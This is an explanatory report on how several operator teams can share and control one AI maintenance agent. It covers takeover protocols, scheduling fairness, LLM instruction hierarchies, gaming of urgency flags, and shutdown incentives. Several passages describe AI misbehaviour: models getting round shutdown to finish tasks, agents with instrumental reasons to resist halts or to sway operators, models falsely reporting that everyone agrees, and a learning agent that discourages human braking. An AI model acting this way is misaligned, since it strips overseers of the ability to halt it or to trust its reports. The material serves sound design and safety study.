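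Read literally, the draft prevents a ground station that isn't in control from stopping the drone, because the drone should reject every command from other stations except a request for control. If the operator at station B sees the drone descending towards a crowd while station A is in control, B has to take over before it can order a stop, and may need A's consent. A builder can avoid this by exempting stop commands from the rule. One of the protocol's designers said in a 2026 discussion that each component decides which commands are risky enough to reject.

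That discussion took place under *development.xml*, a proposal by the developer peterbarker for ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. One participant wanted a simple "steal control" command that always works, while another wanted the primary pilot always to be able to take control. These wishes conflict, because if anyone can always steal control, the primary pilot can't be sure of keeping it. Someone later suggested ranking one station first and letting another authorised station act in its place whenever it loses contact. This removes the worst weakness of fixed rank, but the other stations still can't overrule a primary pilot who is connected and mistaken.

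peterbarker also asked how to stop a "crazy" companion computer, a second computer on board that can steer the drone. The protocol's designers replied that it counts as part of the drone, so the autopilot trusts it. The protocol therefore settles which humans may give orders, but doesn't by itself take control away from software on board. An AI agent would probably run on exactly such a computer. Anyone who borrows this protocol for AI agents should give the agent a token of its own, which a takeover can cancel.

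MAVLink identifies the station in control by an ID number in each message, and the draft has no fencing token. Checking the ID is enough to reject A's late commands while B is in control. But if A takes control back, the same check would accept a delayed command from A's first period in control. MAVLink's optional message signing includes a timestamp that can help detect such messages.

*Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) describes a revised version of the protocol in which one primary station has sole use of manual control, while secondary stations can still send other commands, such as flight plans. The request for control specifies the secondary stations as a range of ID numbers. A user who wants to admit stations 200 and 254 therefore also admits the 53 IDs between them, so the ground-station software now displays a warning.

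Davidsastresas (2025) notes that the original protocol doesn't cover security and assumes that the operators are in touch and cooperating. That assumption is reasonable for two pilots handing a drone from one landing site to another, but not for three teams arguing about a deletion.

For the maintenance agent, "halt when contested" seems best. If one team asks for control and nobody objects, that team gets it. If another team objects or also asks for control, the agent stays in its safe state until two of the three teams agree on who should have control. A team could use this rule to obstruct the others, but the log would show who objected. The rule would be dangerous for an aircraft, because someone has to keep flying it while the pilots disagree.

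### When taking over is worth it

A separate line of research studies when a human should take over from an automated system. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, model one human and one automated controller whose shared goal is to minimise total cost. At each step, one of them is in control. The human can leave the automated controller in charge, try to override it, or accept an agreed handover.

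Let Δ be the expected future cost of leaving the automated controller in charge, minus the cost with the human in charge. Switching costs the human h, for example in attention, and an agreed handover costs the automated side a further a. An override takes effect with probability p. Compared with leaving things as they are, the options cost:

- override: h − pΔ
- agreed handover: h + a − Δ

An override is at least as good as doing nothing when Δ ≥ h/p, and at least as good as an agreed handover when Δ ≤ a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if

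p ≥ h / (h + a).

The override threshold is 0.6 when h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, as in the paper's drone test. If p is 0.7, an override is the best choice when Δ is between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is better when Δ is above 0.67.

A human whose overrides work less than 60% of the time should still override in some cases. Below that threshold, an override is worse than the better of the other two options, which are doing nothing and a handover that the automated side agrees to. A misbehaving AI agent may not agree to a handover, and the human should then override whenever Δ is at least h/p. In an emergency, Δ is likely to be very large. The published switching rule also omits the comparison between an agreed handover and doing nothing. If p and Δ are both 0.4, it recommends a handover with a penalty of 0.5 and a benefit of 0.4.

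In 1,000 simulated drone descents, the model's policy had an average cost of 40.5, which was 6% lower than leaving the human in control throughout and 11% lower than leaving the automated controller in control. A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone was too far off target, had an average cost of 55.3, worse than never switching. The human was a simulated controller with preset values of p, so the test doesn't show how real pilots would behave.

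*Flip-Team*, a companion paper by Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), uses the same equations but defines p as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which may be less than 1 because of delays or the design of the interface. In the drone test, p is how likely the human is to intervene. In one *Flip-Team* simulation, the threshold was 0.636, and overrides became worthwhile only when p reached about 0.68. At p = 0.9, an override was the best choice in 32 of 40 steps. In a lane-keeping simulation, the policy reduced a bound on the worst-case cost by almost 19% compared with full automation, but by only about 1% compared with leaving the human in control.

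This second meaning is more useful to a builder, who can raise p by improving the takeover mechanism. Both papers require p to be less than 1, so neither covers a takeover that always works. But as p approaches 1, the upper limit a/(1 − p) grows without bound. An override is then the best choice whenever Δ exceeds h, and the human doesn't need the agent's agreement.

Both models leave out the other humans. When A and B share an agent, they may have no single loss to minimise, because putting B in control may reduce B's losses and increase A's. B must also consider that A may take control back, in which case B incurs h again for a few more minutes of control. The models build on games in which opponents seize a resource from each other, so the mathematics for rivalry exists, but the cooperative versions drop it. Their threshold therefore can't be used to decide which of the three teams should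 have control.

### Limits on what a new controller can do

People who take over in an emergency make mistakes. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to repair a database late in the evening and deleted the data on the wrong server. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes to its database. Requiring confirmation before deleting a live database might have prevented the mistake.

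*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to drones. The model treats the operator's speech, gestures and clicks as requests. If someone says "go right", the software first checks its confidence in its interpretation. It then plans a move of at most one metre and checks the path for terrain, other drones and the limits of safe flight. If the path is unsafe, the software shortens it until it is safe, or rejects the request if no safe version exists. It keeps checking during the move and makes the drone hover if something goes wrong. The drone must also stay within a small region, such as a sphere with a five-metre radius.

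This design is sensible for small adjustments near people. The tests so far used a simulated drone in a lab, and the model pairs each drone with one operator, so it doesn't cover conflicting requests.

"Stop" should be an exception to these checks, but the published requirements don't make it one. Under the model, the software must never start a manoeuvre in response to a request it has interpreted with low confidence. Doing nothing is the cautious response to an unclear "go left", but after an unclear "stop" it means that the drone carries on. The software should therefore require much less confidence to act on "stop" than on any other command.

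The main objection to such limits is that people take over when they no longer trust the automation, and the limits are themselves automated. In October 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas Flight 72 sent the flight computers false data about the angle between the wings and the airflow. The computers reacted as if the Airbus A330 were close to stalling and pitched its nose down sharply. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not seem to respond. More than 100 people were injured. Stall protection is valuable on nearly every flight, but here it acted on false data and briefly overrode a pilot who was right.

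A faulty or uncooperative AI agent could also block a takeover by reporting that every command is dangerous. The safety check therefore needs data that the agent doesn't write, as does the operators' own monitoring.

The objection is strongest if a failed check can leave the agent in control. The builder can prevent this because removing the agent and obeying the new controller are separate steps. The removal can be unconditional, with limits only on what the new controller does next. If team B takes over and orders the deletion of a table that A also uses, the program can refuse, give the reason, and ask A to confirm. Waiting for A does little harm because the agent has already stopped. A drone has less time, since it can hover while a second operator considers the request only until its battery runs low.

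## Dividing ordinary access among operators

On most days nobody halts the maintenance agent or takes it over, and teams A, B and C just send it routine requests. The agent needs one rule for whose request to carry out next and another for requests that contradict each other. A scheduler can pick the next request without information about what any request is for, but it can't resolve contradictions. If A asks the agent to keep last year's customer table and B asks it to delete the table, the agent can serve both teams in a fair order and A will still lose its data.

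### Whose job comes next

The simplest method is to give each team exclusive use of the agent in turn. For example, team A has it in the morning, B in the afternoon and C in the evening. The teams' jobs don't get mixed up, and it is clear whose job was running when something broke. But the agent sits idle if A has a quiet morning, and B may wait hours to run a two-minute job.

Under round robin, the agent takes one job from each team in turn and skips any team with nothing waiting. This wastes no time, but it doesn't account for how long jobs take. If A's jobs take 20 minutes and B's take two, A gets ten times as much of the agent's time as B.

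Weighted fair queueing, which comes from computer networking, corrects for differences in job length and can also give some operators a larger share. Each job gets a finish tag, equal to the tag of the team's previous job plus the new job's length divided by the team's weight. The agent runs the job with the lowest tag. Suppose all three teams submit a stack of ten-minute jobs at once, and A has a weight of 2 while B and C each have a weight of 1. A's first four jobs get the tags 5, 10, 15 and 20, while the first two jobs from B and from C get 10 and 20. A therefore receives half of the agent's time, and B and C a quarter each.

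The resulting shares meet the standard of max-min fairness if no team could get more of what it wants without taking from a team that has the same or less. Suppose the agent has 60 action slots an hour, and A, B and C want 10, 30 and 50. An equal split would be 20 each, but A needs only 10. Its other 10 slots are split equally between B and C, so the shares are 10, 25 and 25. Round robin gives the same shares when every action takes one slot, because A drops out after ten rounds and B and C alternate for the remaining 30 slots.

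Dividing the slots in proportion to demand would give the teams about 7, 20 and 33. But if C then claimed to want 110 slots, its share would rise to 44 and A's would fall to 4. Under max-min fairness, C gets 25 whether it asks for 50 or 110, so operators who don't fully trust one another have a good reason to prefer max-min fairness.

### Why an agent's jobs are hard to share fairly

A network router can measure a packet before sending it, but nobody can tell in advance how long an agent will take to find out why a backup failed. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for chatbots, where many clients share one server. The server can't predict how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it will write in reply to a prompt. A token also takes longer to write than to read, because the server can read a prompt's tokens in parallel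 but has to write its answer one token at a time.

Most providers limited requests per minute to stop clients from taking too much capacity. Sheng and colleagues point out that such a limit rejects a busy client's requests even when the server is idle. They propose a virtual token counter, which tracks the total service each client has received, weighting input and output tokens separately. When the server has room for another request, it takes one from the waiting client with the lowest total. It updates the totals as it generates tokens, so it doesn't need to predict the length of the output.

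A client returning after a week away would have a very low total and could monopolise the server, so the scheduler raises a returning client's total to keep idle time from building up as credit. Sheng and colleagues proved that the difference in service between two clients who always have requests waiting stays within a fixed limit, at most twice the smallest limit achievable.

Chat requests are fairly independent of one another, but an agent's job may involve 10 to 100 calls to the model, each depending on the ones before, with pauses while tools run. The server keeps the model's working state in memory between calls. If it clears that memory to serve someone else, it has to rebuild the state from the start. In the worst case, a job of k steps that each add c tokens requires processing c + 2c + … + kc = ck(k + 1)/2 tokens. For a 37-step job, this is 703c, compared with 37c if the state stays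 in memory. Switching between operators after every step can therefore waste much of the capacity they share, even though it looks like the fairest policy.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SAGA*, measured this waste on coding tasks. An older version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, spent 38% of its time rebuilding lost state. Their scheduler treats the whole job as the unit, keeps its state in memory during tool calls, and cut the figure to 8%. It divides capacity between operators according to an urgency score:

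score = Σ (work remaining) / (time left before the deadline), summed over the operator's jobs.

In a test with ten simulated customers of different sizes, 99.2% of jobs finished within one and a half times their expected duration under the new scheduler, compared with 67.3% under vLLM. The lightest users gained most, with their share rising from 43.2% to 98.7%. Throughput was about 30% lower than with a scheduler built to finish as many jobs as possible. The comparison with vLLM somewhat overstates the new scheduler's advantage, because the customer test didn't include the newer version of vLLM that Guo and colleagues used elsewhere. Their proof of fairness assumes that total demand fits within capacity. When three teams want a total of 90 slots and there are only 60, the proof doesn't apply, and a score that adds up over jobs favours the team that submits the most.

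Operators mostly care about when their jobs finish, and giving them equal shares at every moment can make some jobs finish later than necessary. Suppose A and B each submit a ten-minute job. If the agent alternates between them in small steps, both finish after about 20 minutes. If it does A's job first, A's finishes after 10 minutes and B's still finishes after 20. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler based on this idea. The scheduler works out the order in which jobs would finish under equal sharing, then gives each job in that order all the resources it can use. Running two document-merging jobs in sequence cut their average completion time from 210 seconds to 166, and neither finished later than under equal sharing.

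Their scheduler has to predict each job's cost. It counts how much memory the job occupies and for how long. With a prompt of p tokens and an answer of d tokens, the cost is about

pd + d²/2,

because the stored text grows with every token written. For a 1,000-token prompt, doubling the answer from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the cost from 1.5 million to 4 million units. A small neural network for each type of agent makes the prediction. Across a mix of agents, the average completion time was 57.5% lower than with the virtual token counter. About 8% of agents finished later, by less than 10% on average.

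Both schedulers divide computer hardware among many agents, whereas the three teams share one agent. The lessons carry over if switching jobs is also slow or disruptive for that agent, and it usually is, because a half-finished migration holds locks and the agent has to reread its notes when it returns. A sensible arrangement is to count the agent minutes each team has used, start the next job from the team with the lowest count, and let each job run to a natural break. The count should use actual rather than estimated times, because otherwise a team could get ahead by describing long jobs as short. The teams can change these rules as often as they like without affecting the stop time, provided that the halt has the separation property.

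### When requests contradict each other

Many contradictions disappear once each operator has authority over particular matters, so that A and B each decide about their own tables. Cases are harder when the teams own something jointly, such as a customer table they both use.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) suggest treating such conflicts over AI systems as problems in social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and other ways to combine conflicting preferences. They mainly discuss how societies control AI development, but two of their points also apply to three teams. First, different decisions may call for different weights, so A's vote can count for more on a table that A uses daily. Second, the people affected should choose the weights, because otherwise whoever sets them decides the outcome in advance.

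A group of operators is in some ways like a single operator who sometimes changes their mind. Even an agent with one operator always acts on past orders, if only because orders take time to arrive, and those orders can conflict. If an engineer asks on Monday for nightly backups and on Tuesday for no jobs after midnight, the agent must combine what the same person wanted at two different times. With a group, the agent must also combine orders that different people give at about the same time.

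When one person gives the orders, the natural rule is that the latest one wins. If that person says "keep" twice and then "delete", the agent should delete, perhaps after checking. In a group, the same rule makes the result depend arbitrarily on who speaks last. Suppose the teams discuss the old customer table in their shared channel, and A says "keep", B says "keep" and C says "delete". An agent that treats each message as a new order will delete the table, but it would have kept it if C had spoken first. The agent should therefore treat all the votes in one decision as simultaneous and combine them by whatever rule the teams have chosen. A later decision should still override an earlier one.

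The teams then have to settle what counts as a new decision. If C can reopen the question at 3 am, when A and B are asleep, C can again win by speaking last. Requiring at least as many votes to reverse a decision as to make it would prevent this.

### Leaving the ranking to the model

Another approach is to write each operator's rank into the prompt and let the language model resolve conflicts. Company rules on rank use only a few levels, but a shared agent may need many more, for different teams, managers, files and other agents.

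*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels. In the 427 coding tasks, a model had to write a short Python program while following style instructions, each tagged with a privilege number. One instruction might require tabs and a higher-ranked one four spaces. A reply passed only if the program worked and followed every style instruction that was not overridden by a higher-ranked one.

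Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of all tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.2%. These scores look worse than they are because one mistake fails the whole task. Coding tasks had six winning instructions on average, so a model with an independent 90% chance of following each one would pass only 0.9⁶ = 53%, even if all its programs worked. Some of the answer checks were also unreliable, and Zhang and colleagues put the highest attainable score at around 80% or more. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

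The pattern of the errors is more worrying than the totals. As the number of levels rose from 6 to 12, with the number of winning instructions held constant, the models' accuracy on coding tasks fell by 7 to 24 percentage points. Accuracy also depended on how the ranks were written. Switching from "1 is highest" to a score where the larger number wins lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the coding tasks by about 8 points each. Changing the scores by up to 3, without changing their order, flipped at least 8% of the results for five of six models. The results should be the same whether the prompt gives B and C scores of 61 and 40 or 60 and 42, because B outranks C either way.

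Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to high improved its result on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%, but that is still far from giving the teams a rule they could rely on.

When nobody states a rank, the order of the messages can determine which instruction a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 freely downloadable models conflicting instructions and changed only how each instruction reached the model. They scored nearly 1.9 million replies, counting only those that followed one of the instructions. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

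This matters for shared agents, whose operators' requests usually arrive in one user message. A team could win an argument simply because its name comes first in the alphabet. (The two lines in this test came from a user and a saved note, so the effect may differ for two named users.)

Later messages can also override a standing policy in the system message, where companies normally put instructions that should outrank the user's. The Qwen 3 models followed such a policy in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later messages. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to respect this ranking, followed it in 63% and 76%. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. The system message also contained the tool descriptions, so the surrounding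 text, rather than the message's role, may explain the difference.

Laddha and colleagues also tried explicit priority numbers. Qwen3.5-122B followed them in 95% of its choices when it reasoned first, up from 76%. But no model reliably kept even two priority levels in order in 95% of its usable replies. At most 2.92% of replies to two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. This may be the worst finding for a shared agent, because the team whose instruction was not followed would usually not find out until it noticed the missing table.

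Conventional software should therefore apply the precedence rule wherever it can, before the model sees the requests, and notify the losing operator. A lookup table of who owns which data gives the same answer regardless of word order. This approach will miss some conflicts, because a person or program must first recognize them, and a request to "free up some space" doesn't mention the customer table it might affect. Yang and colleagues tested models with several users, and tried both stating the policy in the prompt and filtering the requests outside the model. They found that the effects varied between models, and they warn against assuming that either method is enough.

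An agent could also ask the operators and look for a compromise. The same tests included arranging a meeting among people who each revealed some of their availability. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. Weaker models often announced an agreement before everyone had answered. When a decision can't be undone, the software should wait for each operator's reply rather than accept the model's report that everyone agrees.

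Sharing an agent also means dividing access to what it knows. Yang and colleagues tested agents that served both authorised users and users trying to extract confidential data. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round of conversation to 91.1% in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for privacy but gave authorised users only 60.4% of the help they were entitled to. Checking permissions outside the model, before it receives the data, avoids most of this trade-off between privacy and helpfulness.

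### Operators with no common superior

If the three teams belong to one company, a manager can settle whatever the rules don't, but separate companies have no manager in common. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for this situation, in which each party has its own agent and the agents work on something shared, such as a codebase.

Before changing anything, an agent announces what it intends to do and which resources it will touch. A coordinating program compares the announcements. If two overlap, it sends both parties a conflict report, which each can accept or dispute. The parties can settle the conflict themselves or pass it to an arbiter they agreed on beforehand. If nobody resolves it in time, the coordinator rejects any further changes to the disputed resources, while work on everything else continues.

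To prevent changes based on outdated information, the protocol also requires each change to carry a fingerprint of the data it started from. The coordinator rejects the change if somebody else has altered the data since. In the stricter of two modes, agents must get the coordinator's permission before they act.

Most of this would work for one shared agent with several operators if the software around it made the announcements. Suppose B asks the agent to move the customer table while A has a report running on it. The teams would see the overlap before the move started, and if they couldn't agree, the table would stay where it is while C's backups continued. Freezing a customer table during a dispute is a good default, but it favours whoever is content with the way things are. A team that dislikes a planned change can dispute it and stall until time runs out. Freezing would also be wrong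 if the disputed change were an urgent repair.

Everyone also has to trust whoever runs the coordinator, because the coordinator sets the order of changes and enforces the freeze. Three companies would probably want a neutral party to run it, or at least a log that each of them can check.

Qian and colleagues report that their protocol cut a code review by three agents from 132 seconds to 27 in a single run. In the slower version, the agents worked one after another while a human passed messages between them. Removing every wait from that version would still have left 63 seconds of model time, so much of the gain came from working in parallel. The result suggests that announcing intentions takes little time, but it is weaker evidence about parties who want different things. In the two examples the paper describes in detail, a family trip and a shared body of code, the agents compromised quickly.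 In another, the agents disputed a conflict, and an arbiter, also a language model, made a binding decision.

### Operators who expect different things

Operators may also disagree about what will happen. Team A may think a migration is safe while Team B expects it to fail. If the teams had the same beliefs, then by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, a Pareto-optimal policy for the agent would maximise a weighted sum of their interests, with fixed weights. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would serve one operator better without serving another worse.

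Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that fixed weights are no longer enough when beliefs differ. Each operator judges a policy by their own expectations, and a Pareto-optimal agent must then choose, at every step, the action α that maximises

w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁; α] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂; α].

Here wⱼ is operator j's starting weight. Pⱼ(o) is the probability, under j's original beliefs, of everything the agent has observed so far, given what the agent did. Eⱼ[Uⱼ; α] is how well the action would serve j, according to j's beliefs after updating on those observations. An operator whose predictions come true has a larger Pⱼ(o) and so gains influence over time. The same result holds for more than two operators.

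In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the plan, because the colour doesn't change what either of them wants.

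Suppose A and B have equal starting weights, and the maintenance agent runs a risky migration step every night. A thinks the step has a 20% chance of failing each night, and B thinks 50%. After a night without failure, A's weight is multiplied by 0.8 and B's by 0.5, so the ratio of A's weight to B's grows by a factor of 1.6. After five nights without failure, A has about ten times B's weight, and after ten nights about 110 times. The agent would then choose something worth 1 to A over something worth 100 to B.

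This seems hard to accept. Being wrong about the migration doesn't make B's customer records less than a hundredth as important as A's. B would also lose influence over decisions unrelated to the prediction. And an operator who had given zero probability to something that then happened would permanently lose all influence, because its influence would be multiplied by zero.

The defence is that B agreed to the policy. B expected failures, which would have moved the weights in its favour, so it judged the deal a good one. Critch and Russell recognise that the approach helps only if the parties are still willing to honour the agreement once the bets have been settled. Their model also leaves out any control that the operators have after the agent starts work, and the three teams have plenty. A team that can still halt the agent but has almost no influence over it has little reason to let it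 run.

A builder could set a minimum weight for each operator, say 20%. Whenever the minimum changed a decision, the agent would depart from Pareto-optimality, and the teams would give up some of what they had hoped to gain from their bets. That loss is probably worth accepting to keep every team willing to share the agent. A simpler solution is to take the bet out of the agent. Critch and Russell suggest making such bets explicit. For example, A could promise to pay for the repair if the migration fails. B would then get something if its pessimism proved right, and the agent could go on giving both teams' interests the same weight.

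The theorem should affect only routine decisions. An operator's right to halt the agent must not depend on a weight that shrinks when that operator makes a bad forecast, because someone who has wrongly predicted disaster ten times may still be the only one watching when a disaster happens.

### Routine requests marked as urgent

Any system that serves urgent jobs first gives operators a reason to call their jobs urgent. How much damage this does is easy to estimate with standard queueing formulas. Take the maintenance agent at its usual 80% load, with exponential job lengths. A job marked urgent goes ahead of all the others but doesn't interrupt the one in progress. If ρᵤ is the share of the agent's time that goes to urgent jobs, the average waits are

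urgent: 8 / (1 − ρᵤ) minutes

ordinary: 8 / ((1 − ρᵤ) × 0.2) minutes.

Suppose that one job in ten is really urgent and that each team submits a third of the jobs.

| Who marks jobs as urgent | Urgent jobs wait | Ordinary jobs wait |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone honestly | 9 minutes | 43 minutes |
| C marks everything, A and B are honest | 12 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Everyone marks everything | 40 minutes | – |

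C cuts its average wait from 40 minutes to 12 by marking every job urgent, and the other teams' ordinary jobs wait about 15 minutes longer. A and B then have good reason to do the same. Once they do, the average wait returns to 40 minutes for everybody, but jobs that really are urgent wait 40 minutes instead of 9.

Deadlines have the same weakness if operators set their own. Under the urgency score that Guo and colleagues use, a job with ten minutes of work left and an hour until its deadline scores 10/60, or 0.17. If its owner claims it is due in 20 minutes, it scores 0.5 and gets three times the priority. The problem did not arise in their tests because they derived each deadline from the job's expected length.

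Agents that give way to more urgent work can also be exploited by false claims of urgency. In one example from Qian and colleagues, two agents wanted to edit the same files. One said it was fixing a critical security flaw, and the other gave way because its own tidying could wait. This was the right result because the flaw was real. But an agent that learned from this that such claims win access would also make them when they were false.

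The crudest remedy is a quota, such as five urgent jobs per team each week. This limits the damage, but a team can't submit a sixth job as urgent even when the problem is real, and teams with no urgent problems may still use up their quota before the week ends.

Charging teams extra minutes for urgent jobs adapts better. The scheduler already counts the minutes each team has used, so it can count an urgent job double. A ten-minute urgent job then adds 20 minutes to the team's total, and the team waits longer for its next ordinary job. Nobody else has to judge whether the job was urgent, because the team decides whether speed now is worth a delay later. The charge deters a team only if it expects to need the agent again soon.

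With later review, the agent accepts every claim of urgency when it is made, and reviewers check a sample afterwards. Because some false claims go unchecked, the penalty must be larger than the time a false claim saves, which is about 35 minutes of waiting when everybody else is honest. If reviewers check one claim in five, a team caught cheating must lose more than 35 × 5 = 175 minutes, or nearly three hours, for cheating to leave the team worse off on average. Reviewers also need a written definition of "urgent", or the teams will argue about the review too.

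None of these remedies should apply when an operator orders a halt. An exhausted quota would block the halt, a charge would make operators hesitate to order one, and prior review would add minutes or hours to a stop time of 26 seconds.

Reviewing a halt afterward is fine, as long as the operator isn't penalized for an honest mistake. The teams should also make sure that nobody can jump the queue by ordering a halt. Otherwise, C could halt the agent in the middle of A's long job and get its own job in first. Keeping the interrupted job's place in the queue and leaving the lost minutes out of A's count prevents this.

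## Giving the agent no reason to resist or favour a halt

The program that enforces a halt doesn't need the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent has no way around it. But an agent that gains from staying on has a reason to look for one, such as using a forgotten database password. It also has a reason to influence the operators, for example by taking risky plans to whichever team objects least. Builders would prefer an agent with no such reasons.

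An agent can resist a halt without having a survival instinct. Suppose the maintenance agent prefers to finish more jobs, meaning that it reliably acts to do so. A halted agent finishes nothing, so avoiding halts serves its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Conversely, an agent that is penalised heavily for every mistake may prefer a halt, because a halted agent makes none. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews tests in which some leading models of 2025 got round a shutdown to finish their task, though clearer instructions mostly prevented this.

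### Learning as if halts never happened

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If people often interrupt a certain job, the agent may learn to avoid that job, or to avoid the interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong tackled this problem in a 2016 paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They start from the agent's policy π, which is its rule for choosing actions, and apply an "interruption operator" to it. (This is a mathematical term and has nothing to do with the people who give orders.) The result is

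INT(π) = the interruption policy with probability θ while someone is pressing the button, and π otherwise.

An interruption replaces the agent's choice of action with one from an interruption policy, such as "do nothing" or "undo the last batch", and changes nothing else in the environment. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

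Some learning methods already have this property. Suppose the maintenance agent can run a backup worth 6 or start a migration worth 10 on completion, and team A makes it abandon half of its migrations just before the last step. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate Q of what action a is worth in situation x by moving it towards

r + γ max Q(y, a′),

where r is the reward, y is the next situation, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in y. The best action available before the last step is to finish, so Q-learning values the migration at 10 (ignoring the discount), even though A often prevents the finish. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually took next. It averages the finished and abandoned migrations, arrives at 5, and chooses the backup.

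Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The changed version updates with the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

The result depends on how the software records an interruption. If it records that the agent chose to finish and got nothing, Q-learning will also value the migration at 5. It has to record that the agent's action changed from "finish" to "stop".

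The proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action, so they allow it to ignore some interruptions, though fewer over time. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a schedule in which the probability of obeying an interruption at step t is θ = 1 − c/log t. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore 7% of interruptions after a million steps. The schedule is this slow because it covers an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and the researchers expect faster schedules to work in practice. Because a real halt can't be optional, a builder could use this method for interruptions during training and leave real halts to the enforcing program, which carries out every one.

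MIRI, a research institute in California, explains that a safely interruptible agent acts as though it will never be interrupted again. This gives it no motive to resist a halt or to prepare for one, for example by working in small batches so that a halt does less damage. The conventional software therefore has to provide the safe state.

### Operators who interrupt at different rates

A naive learner can come to favour operators who halt it less often. Suppose operator A's jobs are worth 10 and operator B's are worth 9. A checks closely and halts one job in five, which then earns nothing, while B never checks. A learner that averages its rewards values A's jobs at 8 and B's at 9, so it favours B. A gets worse service because it is more careful, and once it notices, it has a reason to stop checking. Q-learning with accurate records avoids this bias because it values the jobs at 10 and 9.

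Deleting the interrupted jobs from the training data can make the agent underestimate the risk of an action. If one migration in ten goes wrong and A halts exactly those, the remaining data will contain no failures, and the agent will learn that migrations are safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out this danger. Their proof avoids it by assuming that whether an interruption happens depends on the situation and the chosen action, not on how the action turns out. In practice, operators often halt an agent because they can see how the action is turning out.

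El Mhamdi and colleagues mainly study several agents that learn at the same time. In their example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close together. Adam often takes over to brake and Bob never does, but Adam is afraid to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because this keeps both cars moving fast. Adam's brake still works, but the learned behaviour deters him from using it.

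Using a safely interruptible method in each car separately would not prevent this. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the agents are safe from such effects if each one sees what all the others did and updates its estimates in a way that doesn't depend on the interruptions. Interruptions can mislead agents that see only their own actions, even in a trivial game. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match, while interruptions push the second agent towards 1. The first agent then finds that 0 earns fewer points, although the rules haven't changed. The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to discard those steps. This also protects against an operator who uses interruptions to teach another operator's agent bad habits.

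These proofs cover agents that keep a table of values for a finite number of situations. Developers usually train language models by rewarding what the model actually did, so their training is more like Sarsa than Q-learning. An agent with a memory can also pick up the bias after training, for example from its own note that "team A usually stops migrations". The results are a good guide to keeping records, but they guarantee nothing about the three teams' agent.

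### Deferring to someone who knows better

A builder can try to make halts useful to the agent instead of hiding their effect from it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that wants whatever its human wants but isn't sure what that is. The agent is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the agent off when U is negative.

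Suppose the agent thinks that deleting an old table has a 70% chance of being worth 4 and a 30% chance of being worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the human prevents the bad deletions. In general, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)},

which is 1.8 here. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks that the action might be good and might be bad. The agent therefore welcomes the off switch as a source of information.

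The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that deference depends on how confident the agent is in its own judgement and how confident it is in the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold for a common model of human error, in which the human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it waits only when

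|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

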